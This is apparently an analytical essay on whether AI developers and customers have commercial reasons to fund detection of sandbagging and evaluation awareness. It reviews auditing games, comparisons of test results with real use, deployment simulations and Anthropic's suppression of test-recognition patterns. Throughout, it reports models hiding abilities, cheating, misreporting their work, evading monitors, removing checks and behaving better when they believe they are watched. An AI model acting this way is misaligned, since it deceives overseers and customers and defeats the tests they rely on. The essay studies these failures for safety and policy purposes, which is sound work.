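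The method worked much less well when the model could tell whether it was in training or in real use. With the very weak supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, imitation reduced the sandbagging and reinforcement learning then partly brought it back, because the model learned to answer correctly in training but could still hold back afterwards. The tasks were also short, and a long programming job offers many more places to make a subtle mistake. The researchers had trained the sandbagging into the model, so it may have been easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops by itself.

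### What product training leaves without a payer

Developers already train their models on examples and with reinforcement learning to improve their products. If a model were hiding some of its debugging skill, this training would probably recover much of it without anyone asking why it was missing. Product budgets therefore pay for some recovery of withheld capabilities, so premises 1 and 2 are too strong if they cover every way of recovering them.

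However, a developer training a model for a product has little reason to fund detection. Suppose a model's score on debugging tasks rises from 60% to 85% after a round of training. The developer has a better product to sell and no commercial reason to investigate whether the model learned a new skill or had been hiding one, because the answer would not improve the product. The answer would matter for safety, since a model that hid one ability may be hiding others. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that detection also matters for checking whether the training has worked.

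Training a model on commercial tasks may not recover a hidden ability that nobody wants to sell. In the auditing game, training Oak on an example from a test of general reasoning raised its score on that test by seven points but did not improve its performance on the hacking challenges, where it was sandbagging. Cedar, which sandbagged on almost everything, improved on other tasks as well. So if a model selectively sandbags on questions about pathogens, training it to write better software may not improve its answers to them. To recover that ability, somebody would have to write a correct demonstration of the dangerous task. Such a demonstration has little product value and carries its own risks. In the private-value formula, B is close to zero while C may be very large.

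More general training would not need such demonstrations, but it failed in the auditing game. The testers trained models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but neither sandbagger improved, and most of their test scores got worse. Earlier studies had more success with this approach, perhaps because their training examples were closer to the tests.

The set of abilities that nobody wants to sell also changes with the market. Hacking is clearly no longer in it, since OpenAI uses Astra's scores to promote the model. Product teams now have a reason to bring out as much defensive security skill as they can, and a good deal of attacking skill will come with it. The same could happen in parts of biology useful for making drugs. The remaining abilities that no company would pay to find may be fairly few, but they probably include some of the most dangerous.

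Open-ended research is the most likely source of commercial demand for detection. Developers may be unable to write a perfect example of a research project for the model to imitate, and reinforcement learning needs a judge who can tell good work from bad. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that developers may then have to train on tasks they can check and hope that the effect carries over, which it did not for Oak. A developer that relies on its own model for research could lose months of work to sandbagging that it cannot train away, so it should be willing to pay for detection.

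OpenAI's investigation of Astra fits this description, although the company would have had strong safety reasons to do it anyway. The commercial motive grows as developers hand more of their own research to models. But it is strongest for research that improves products, and Astra's shortfall was in safety research.

### The size of the effort

*Sandbagging evals*, a page in Shallow Review's 2025 review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people were working on tests for sandbagging. The estimate does not count product teams that bring out hidden abilities without looking for them. The page lists eight pieces of work, including Anthropic's study of automated researchers and an update on sandbagging investigations at UK AISI.

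Even 50 people is a small number for a problem that could undermine the tests developers base their safety decisions on. Either weak commercial demand or a shortage of good ideas would explain it. The main criticism Shallow Review records is that the experiments are contrived and the models in them are playing along with a dramatic story. Someone who accepts that criticism may think 50 people is enough, or even too many.

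Companies' publication records are less discouraging. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of the 2,157 papers published by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), 383, or about 18%, were about safety and reliability, compared with 795 of the 6,104 papers (13%) from six leading American universities.

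The paper still argues that companies may avoid research, or keep quiet about results, that could hurt a product's sales or prompt regulators to act. Its main evidence is that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, persuasion or legal liability. Sandbagging research, by contrast, is part of pre-release testing, which is one of the areas the companies favour. The totals don't show how many of the 383 papers were about sandbagging, and they exclude system cards, where a company might well report it.

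Developers disclose some unflattering information. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra as saying that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, writes that Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns of models lowering their scores on dangerous-capability tests, either on human instructions or by their own choice.

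These disclosures are evidence that developers do not hide everything inconvenient on this subject, but they are weaker evidence about demand. OpenAI made its admission about a product it was about to sell, which suggests that it did not expect the admission to drive away many customers. A database software company, by contrast, would be unlikely to write that it could not tell whether its product was losing records.

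### Whether anyone can sell it

Some people in AI safety think the field relies too much on grants and should try harder to sell its work. They point out that a handful of donors fund most non-profit research, so an organisation can lose its income when one of them changes its mind, whereas a company can turn to many investors. Sales also show whether anyone finds the work useful, which a grant application does not. A company whose tools run inside its customers' systems learns how those systems fail in practice. Once a safety tool is on the market, customers can adopt it and governments can require it without having to research and develop it themselves.

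Supporters often compare AI safety with cybersecurity, which became a large industry as break-ins grew more expensive. They add that a missing product does not prove a lack of demand, since many successful companies have sold things that nobody had offered properly before. This is a fair reason not to infer too much from how few people sell sandbagging tests today.

Critics reply that customers pay for what helps them now, and that a company founded to improve safety will drift towards whatever sells. A start-up built to detect sandbagging would probably find more buyers for a filter against prompt injection, or for a service that gets better performance out of a model, as XBOW did with GPT-5. The comparison with cybersecurity is also weaker here, because a break-in usually costs the victim money and often comes to light eventually, whereas no customer has a loss to insure against if a model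 deliberately fails a safety test and nobody finds out.

A testing firm could sell tests of AI models to buyers of work that is hard to check. For example, a software company could plant 20 flaws in its own code, ten easy and ten hard, and hire a model to review it. If the model reported all the easy flaws but only two of the hard ones, while a rival reported eight of the hard ones, the company would know which to buy. Some withheld effort would show up as a lower score, as long as the model did not recognise the planted flaws. But the customer would be paying to learn how well the model performs. The test would not show whether the weaker model was hiding something, and the customer would not need to know.

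CheatBench, a ranking of how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, shows what a measure aimed at buyers might look like. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats' on tasks* reports that Grok had a 78% probability of cheating, Gemini and DeepSeek 75% each, and Claude Opus 5.5 11%. Cheating affects customers, who may receive a faked picture instead of the three-dimensional model they ordered. IT Brew asks whether businesses should consider the ranking when choosing a model, which would amount to commercial demand if they did. But a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, produced the ranking, and one of its researchers says businesses can sometimes manage the problem with simple instructions, such as telling the model to do its own work.

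Buyers are not known to use any equivalent ranking for sandbagging, and there is no clear public example of a customer commissioning a sandbagging test or a procurement standard requiring one. Some such work may exist, because developers and outside testers keep many of their contracts private. Anthropic staff took part in both experiments described above, alongside researchers from a government institute, a university and non-profit organisations. Anthropic's participation shows that at least one developer is willing to contribute, but not that it expects to earn anything from the work.

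A buyer who wanted to put such a requirement in a contract would also have to specify a test. The testers in the auditing game could work directly on the models, and after 240 person-hours they were still wrong about three out of five of them.

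## Who would pay to find behaviour that changes under test

Customers care more directly about how a model behaves than about abilities it never shows. A company that gives a coding agent (a model that uses tools to complete long programming tasks) access to its files wants to know whether the agent will delete any without permission. If the developer's test wrongly shows that it won't, the company may not learn of the problem until it loses files.

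Who loses from a misleading test depends on which way it is wrong. If an agent deletes files without permission in 2% of test runs but 10% of real jobs, customers lose files, and the developer loses customers once they work out why. If the figures are reversed, the agent is safer than it looks, but the developer may delay the launch or make the agent ask before every deletion, which annoys customers and reduces sales. An agent might also recognise the test but delete files at the same rate as in real jobs. The score is then accurate and nobody loses, although the developer can't know that without checking.

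A developer therefore has a good commercial reason to look for behaviour that is worse in tests, because finding it saves money instead of incurring the cost C in the private-value formula. Finding behaviour that is better in tests can bring delay and extra safeguards, as with a hidden ability. A developer that follows these incentives will investigate its disappointing results but not its favourable ones. If five of its tests are too harsh and five too lenient, it will correct only the harsh ones and judge its model too favourably.

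### Six models that did worse in a test

OpenAI found a difference between its agents' behaviour in a safety test and in real use, and it was in the direction a developer would hope for. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' success in the test with their success at similar decisions in real use. They looked at long tasks in which an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. According to the news site Infobae, the test measures whether agents respect warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

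All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

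A model that tries to pass a test can fail because it guesses wrong about what is being tested. Suppose an agent is clearing out a folder and finds a note that says to delete nothing until Friday. The agent should stop if the test is about respecting warnings, but it should ignore the note if the test is about prompt injection and an attacker planted it.

Those percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the result, since a model that reads a warning carefully may be more likely both to obey it and to guess the aim. So Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct aim or an incorrect one changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions. This is good evidence that a model's idea of the aim can change its score, though telling a model that the test is about respecting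 warnings nearly gives it the answer. The largest gaps also appeared in the models that most often stated a wrong aim, which fits this explanation, but six models are too few to rule out chance.

Another weakness of the comparison, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. People who write tests tend to choose difficult situations, whereas many warnings in everyday programming are easy to follow. Some of the gap may come from that difference rather than from recognising a test.

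Even so, a developer could profit from a result like this. Suppose the developer lets an agent work unattended only if it respects at least 80% of warnings. An agent that scores 50% in the test but would manage 80% in real use stays off the market, and the developer loses sales until someone discovers the error. OpenAI is starting to track this gap directly. It says it wants to know how well test results carry over to real use, which serves safety as much as sales.

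Customers have less at stake. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published a month after the study, reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A buyer choosing between two agents mainly needs to know which is better. If every score is too low by about the same amount, the buyer will still choose correctly and has no reason to pay for a correction. But the gaps between test scores and real use varied in size, so two models with similar scores could still be ranked in the wrong order.

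### A model that cheated less when told of the test

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found the opposite effect in a small test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. peralice gave the model an artificial task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

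peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. Such tests are expensive, so peralice tried only the most informative change from an earlier experiment. peralice first called the model paranoid in the post's title, but dropped that description after a reader's comment raised doubts.

This result may be compatible with OpenAI's finding that merely announcing an evaluation has no significant effect. The added line also told Fable 5.2 that the test measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the test's aim. The models differ too, and the same hint had no effect on Fable 5.1.

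Results on other tasks give a buyer more reason to worry. In a wider set of cheating tests that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Some runs that first looked like marking errors were cases where Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solution. It also exploited weaknesses in the marking of an ordinary programming task. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak marking about as often as Opus 5.5.

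If so, a company that chose Fable 5.2 because it cheated a third as often in tests would get little of the honesty it was paying for. This is a stronger source of demand than OpenAI's result, because the test misleads the buyer about which model is better. A rival developer losing sales to a model that is only better at recognising tests would also gain by showing that, especially where public rankings of cheating influence buyers.

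Developers can also mislead themselves in this way. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to follow a written rule against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking instructions. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the training also made the models mention tests more explicitly, and covert actions increased when the researchers removed that awareness from the models' reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. A developer that pays for such training to make its product more reliable has a commercial reason to find out how much of the improvement its customers will see.

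Grading can also bring out bad behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes Hacker Opus, a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on the worst tasks it could find. The model readily cheated on benchmarks but refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It would help once Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Someone who tested it only in that setting would overestimate the danger in an ordinary chat. But real work can also look like a graded task, such as when a software company tells an agent that automated tests will check its code. Anthropic set out to produce a bad model, so the case does not show that any model on sale behaves this way.

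### How often models notice

Models have become much more likely to notice tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model his team saw raise the possibility of a test unprompted, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Anthropic now reports that awareness appears to affect the model's behaviour in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

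Unlike the remark from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic figures are based on a model's internal workings. Anthropic has one AI system examine these during a simulated conversation and another score the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the first system found a link between the model's awareness of being tested and a particular choice or action.

Yet a customer cannot tell from the 43% figure whether those choices made Mythos 5.2 look safer or more dangerous. cheema complains that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The audit is too favourable if the model was more careful because it recognised the audit, but could be too harsh if the model misread the aim, as OpenAI's models often did. Anthropic may have left out an estimate because the effect is hard to measure, but it was able to release the model without one, which suggests that customers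 were not insisting on it.

According to Kumari, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that the company's models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. Both problems would make behavioural tests weaker evidence that a model is safe. Models may also understand Anthropic's monitoring better than the company thinks, which would reduce its confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in it.

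Models also mistake real use for tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study that asked nine models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts, half of them from real use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all the models guessed "test" too often. A customer may therefore sometimes get a model's test behaviour in real use, which helps the customer if the model behaves better in tests and harms them if it behaves worse.

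Ordinary product training may be producing some evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stage of o3's training that aimed only to make the model more capable. Over that stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3's reasoning recognised the test as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on any such tests. They use the term metagaming more broadly, for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task. Metagaming increased even on some tasks where o3's reasoning did not get longer, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase.

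Later safety training had mixed results. On an impossible programming task that tests whether the model will falsely claim success, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that encourages a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification and similar misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. A customer whose records are accurate has no reason to pay to find out, even though the difference could matter later in a situation the training did not cover.

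### Forecasts from real conversations

Premise 2 is that product budgets will not fund this research. Perhaps the best evidence against it is Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method for predicting how a new model will behave, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who let it use their data, strips out identifying details, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. It counts how often the new replies go wrong and uses this as a forecast, which it can compare with what happens after release.

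OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in advance, and tested the method retrospectively on earlier models. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in every 100,000 replies, the forecast might be 15 or just under 7. The worst errors were much larger.

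The method usually predicted correctly whether a problem would get better or worse. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examines 13 cases in which the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of more than 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, while the deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for launch decisions got it right in seven, barely better than chance.

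The simulated conversations also gave the models few signs that they were tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It gave the same label to almost all of the material from traditional programming benchmarks.

A product team would find much of this useful. For example, the method could have caught "calculator hacking" before release. In this behaviour, a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search, which customers dislike whether or not it is dangerous. OpenAI says the same approach could forecast any property of a model in use, presumably including whether its answers are too long or its code breaks more often. Once a company has paid to build the system, each new forecast is fairly cheap. In the private-value formula, these extra uses raise B, and the low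 cost of each forecast lowers k.

OpenAI presents the method as part of its safety review and does not say which budget pays for it, so it is not clear proof of commercial demand. The method also gives OpenAI a more realistic test without showing why the old one was misleading, so the demand it meets resembles XBOW's demand for elicitation. But OpenAI had to measure evaluation awareness to check that its simulation was realistic, so demand for good forecasts supports at least some of this research.

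That demand is likely to recur with each new model. By December 2026, OpenAI was warning that tests which seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A model can recognise even a simulation based on a real task if the tools return inconsistent answers. This is a particular problem for agents, whose work may involve hundreds of tool calls. When OpenAI used 120,000 of its employees' agent sessions to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, it used a second model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, the simulated sessions fooled a judge only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the second model the original session, the project's code and a database of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

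OpenAI also has reasons to pay as a user of its own models. It gave some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the one that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI says monitoring then revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It suspended access, wrote new tests based on this behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access. A company using such a model for its own research loses working time whenever its tests miss a problem like this.

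Outsiders cannot easily sell the same service, because developers keep their conversation records private. When OpenAI tried its method on 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. A forecast from public data is still useful to a government or researcher with nothing better, but a customer would get a more accurate one from the developer, which is also trying to sell the customer the model.

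### Where usage logs run out

The evidence so far suggests that product teams will pay for forecasts they can check against usage logs, but not for forecasts about rare, severe situations that no log contains.

OpenAI says Deployment Simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a run of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it, yet a service that handled a billion conversations a month would produce about 100 such failures in that time. A larger run would help, but checking every conversation for an unknown failure would cost more, and the failure may depend on circumstances that no past user has created.

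Common failures are easier to find, perhaps without any research on evaluation awareness. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which also offers a tool for analysing what agents do. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded oversight in about 2%, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved their work. A company that tried such an agent on 200 of its own jobs would expect about four cases of each failure and would have less than a 2% chance of seeing no cases of a given one. Because the jobs would be real, the agent would have few signs that it was being tested.

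But the same trial would have a 98% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 jobs. If that failure would destroy the company's customer database, it would surely pay something to avoid it. The company can't tell, though, whether a forecast of one in 10,000 is more accurate than a forecast of one in a million. A careful tester and a careless one could both sell it a reassuring number, and it might be years before either turned out to be wrong.

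Some developers do pay to look for rare failures. OpenAI gives AI agents, which it calls auditors, a lot of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave. The auditors change the task, watch the response and adjust their next attempt. OpenAI says they have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. It wants the results to become a core part of its case that its models are safe. This spending goes beyond the proposed boundary for product teams, but it is not obviously commercial. Some of the failures would certainly harm customers, though, and a product team that heard a model was inventing records would want that fixed.

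Common misconduct can also go unnoticed in logs, because somebody has to recognise that what the agent did was wrong. OpenAI warns that its monitors may overlook misconduct, and that detecting some kinds depends on the model's written reasoning remaining informative. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. A forecast could therefore perfectly match what was found in the logs and still be wrong, because both left out the same misconduct.

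Some customers don't allow the developer to keep logs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model working with data too sensitive to retain may conclude that nobody is likely to check its actions later. If its good behaviour depended on being watched, it could behave worse for those customers than for others. A bank or hospital in this position would have a strong commercial interest in knowing whether that was happening, but the developer would have no records to check, so the customer would have to keep and examine its own.

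Paying to fix only what shows up in the logs may make this worse. When developers catch misconduct in real use, they turn it into new tests and improve the model until it passes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this could repeatedly favour models that misbehave only where monitoring is weak. Each round would remove failures that customers can see, so the product would appear to be improving.

The rarest cases are also harder to check because Hsu and Arnesen's method needs real decisions to compare with the test. Warnings come up often enough in programming for OpenAI to find them in its records. But a developer may want to know whether an agent would sabotage the system that oversees it if it had a good chance of succeeding. An auditor can construct that situation, and the agent may behave perfectly, but if no user has ever put an agent in that position, there is no real-use figure to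 compare with the test result. The developer could make the test more realistic and measure how often the agent mentions being tested, but it could not show a paying customer that the result was right.

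## Why a developer may prefer not to know

Even if a developer could trust a test for rare or hidden behaviour, it might not want the result, because a bad finding can delay a release. If a model would earn $3m a day (an invented figure), four extra weeks of work on safeguards would cost $84m in sales, minus any sales that were only postponed.

Safeguards also require ongoing computing power. Once OpenAI suspected in August 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, not only in tests and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

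A written finding can also help the other side in a lawsuit. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a legal guide warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later implicate the company. It cites Grimshaw v. Ford, an American case in which Ford's internal communications about a risk counted against it. The paper concludes that companies will tend not to document dangers unless required to. A report that a model was hiding its hacking ability would be awkward evidence if a hospital later sued the developer over an attack that used the model.

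Some findings undermine a claim the developer wants to make. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its "most aligned" model, meaning the one that best behaved as intended. But Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness.

A developer that searches hard for problems in its models may also attract scrutiny that less curious rivals escape. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI reviewed its models' activity after an incident in July 2026 and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A rival that had the same problem but never searched for it would not know to notify anyone, and might look safer. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess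 a model's alignment because the model's outputs too often mentioned being tested. A model that recognised tests just as often, but did not mention them in its outputs, might have been assessed.

### Hiding a result, declining to look, and looking badly

The model in the earlier example solved 20 of 200 hacking challenges, and a score of 100 would have called for tighter safeguards. If its developer tested it again with better tools, got 150, and published only the first score, it would be hiding a result. The second test would leave logs and computing bills, and some of the staff would know about it, so a whistle-blower or a court order could reveal the higher score.

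Companies sometimes don't explain even failures that the public already knows about. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and Casper and colleagues describe how Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. If a developer concealed a sandbagging result, users would not have seen anything to ask about.

A developer that chooses not to test for sandbagging has no result to leak, though it may have a record of a rejected budget request. Outsiders can still notice the omission by comparing published reports. For instance, one Anthropic system card has a section on possible sandbagging in tests of dangerous abilities. If a rival's card has no such section, the rival either did not test for it or did not publish what it found.

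Third, the developer may run a second test but give it only one afternoon and a simple prompt. The model solves 22. The published report now looks complete and reassuring, and an outsider can discover the weakness only by repeating the test with more effort. Even then, the outsider couldn't tell whether the weakness was intentional, because a rushed or understaffed team would have produced the same report. This is probably the safest course for a developer that prefers not to know.

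### Correcting only the tests that look bad

A developer can end up with too favourable a picture without doing any of these things. For example, a developer might run ten tests of misconduct, each with a true rate of 10%. Five wrongly show 5% and five show 15%, so the average is correct. The developer investigates the five high scores, finds real flaws in those tests and corrects the scores to 10%. The average falls to 7.5%, below the true rate.

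Every correction was right, so an auditor who checked each one would find nothing wrong. The problem is that nobody investigated the other five tests.

A developer has less reason to look for errors in a test that makes its model look safe, because correcting them can undermine a safety claim and delay a launch. This bias can arise even in good faith. An engineer who sees an alarming score just before a launch will naturally ask whether the test is broken, and is less likely to ask that about a good score.

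OpenAI has published welcome corrections of this kind. It compared six models and found that all of them did better in real use than in a safety test. After the July incident, it measured how readily a model would break into computer systems during a hacking test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. These findings may well be right, but they are also the ones a developer would most like to make.

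More realistic testing can make a model look worse, which its developer may not welcome. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares ordinary automated audits of two Anthropic models with longer, more realistic ones. In the realistic audits, the number of conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with a bad but legitimate-looking request to a concerning degree rose from four to 19. For Claude Opus 4.8, the number with misreporting or similar problems in long tasks rose from five to 14. The original audits were too short, and gave the models too few tools, for much of this behaviour to appear.

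A developer that adopted the better audit would have to report worse scores than a rival that kept the old one, even though the models had not changed.

### Suppressing the signs of test recognition

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to check a flattering result. Anthropic gave the model 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. The model did not misbehave in any of them, but its output mentioned a possible test in more than 80%.

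To find out whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test, the researchers altered its internal activity. A language model represents an idea such as "this is fictional" partly as a pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Researchers can weaken such a pattern while the model is running.

Researchers chose 14 patterns that seemed related to recognising tests. Four had grown stronger during training when the model faced tests of misconduct, and six came from less systematic searches. The other four came from comparing pairs of prompts, such as one saying the assistant was being tested and one saying it was talking to a user.

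Weakening any of the 14 patterns made the model mention tests less often, and weakening some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of the scenarios. Disturbing ten randomly chosen patterns by the same amount never made it misbehave, so the misbehavior was not simply the result of interfering with the model.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | Sonnet 4.5, signs of test recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4, unaltered |
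|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 0% | 0% | not stated |

*Share of scenarios in which the model misbehaved, from Anthropic's system card.*

On the first test, the older Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11 percentage points more often than the unaltered Sonnet 4.5. The strongest suppression reduced that gap to two or three points. The smaller gap may understate the real improvement, since Anthropic did not report applying the suppression to Sonnet 4, which might also have behaved worse. On the sabotage test, Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its improvement over Sonnet 4 under suppression.

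In longer simulated conversations, suppression made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions. In one, the model managed a mine and learned that runoff was poisoning people downstream. The unaltered model said this looked like a test and refused to take part, but with one pattern weakened, the model kept production going.

Anthropic warns that some of the patterns it weakened might combine test recognition with good conduct, in which case weakening them would suppress both. Weakening the patterns may also have damaged the model's reasoning. The result could occur without any scheming by the model, because noticing a test could simply remind it of its principles. But a customer whose work gave the model no such reminder would not benefit.

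Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that test recognition was probably not the main reason for the better scores, because the model also improved in realistic situations where it could not know it was being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a similar suppression did not increase self-preservation bias in two other models. The method was not feasible on Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned tests more often than any other model in the study and also showed little bias. The paper leaves open whether Haiku was well behaved or hiding something.

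Anthropic ran this experiment on its own product and published the result, which counts against the idea that developers always avoid such findings. But the result did not overturn the company's main claim, since even the altered Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved at least as well as earlier models. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the company would have done if the new model had behaved worse than they did.

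Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. Critics complain that it still has not rerun all of its alignment tests with test recognition suppressed, even though it has described some of them as sensitive to evaluation awareness. But suppression can make a model less capable, which makes the results harder to interpret. Supporters of using suppression more widely reply that researchers could compare the results with those from random changes to the model that reduce its capability equally.

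In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that evaluation awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". That could be true on average even if the effects on particular tests are large, as the results for Sonnet 4.5 show.

### Weak testing is not proof of motive

In his 2025 post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, accused the leading developers of drawing conclusions that their tests did not support.

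AI companies rarely explained why a test score meant that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI thought the fourth was becoming too easy to be useful. The company still concluded that o3 had not crossed its danger threshold, without saying what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human performance. Anthropic reported thresholds for many of its biology tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

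His other complaint is under-elicitation. On a group of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51, so the gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

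Both complaints have drawn replies. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman accepts that there may be a good reason for the gap. He also says that he cherry-picked his examples, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. Even the better tests did not show that Meta's model was dangerous. Some readers defended high danger thresholds, arguing that short tests exaggerate how useful a model would be in a long real project. Companies have also explained more since 2025. OpenAI, for example, now warns that its scores are only a lower bound.

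These examples show weak effort, but not that anyone wanted a low score. Google DeepMind's case is evidence against that motive, since the company itself published the higher figure. Better evidence of motive would come from comparing a developer's effort on tests where a high score helps sell the model with its effort on tests where a high score triggers safeguards. If the effort was equally poor on both, lack of time or skill would be the more likely explanation.

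### When a dangerous result is good publicity

A frightening test result can also help promote a model. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evidence of scheming or hacking ability supports a developer's claim to be building something very powerful. Such results draw attention from the press, social media and company founders. A developer can encourage such findings through the access it gives testers and the results it features in its system cards. On this view, discovering that a model had been hiding its skill could even help the developer, because the model would look more capable and more sophisticated.

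But Leicht notes that a headline about a scheming model is almost as good for publicity if the model schemes in 1% of cases as in 50%. A developer seeking attention therefore has little reason to pay for tests of evaluation awareness, which would make the measured rate more accurate. Leicht was writing around the time of OpenAI's o1, when alarming results had little effect on releases. OpenAI gained publicity from Astra's hacking scores, but it also had to pay for more monitoring.

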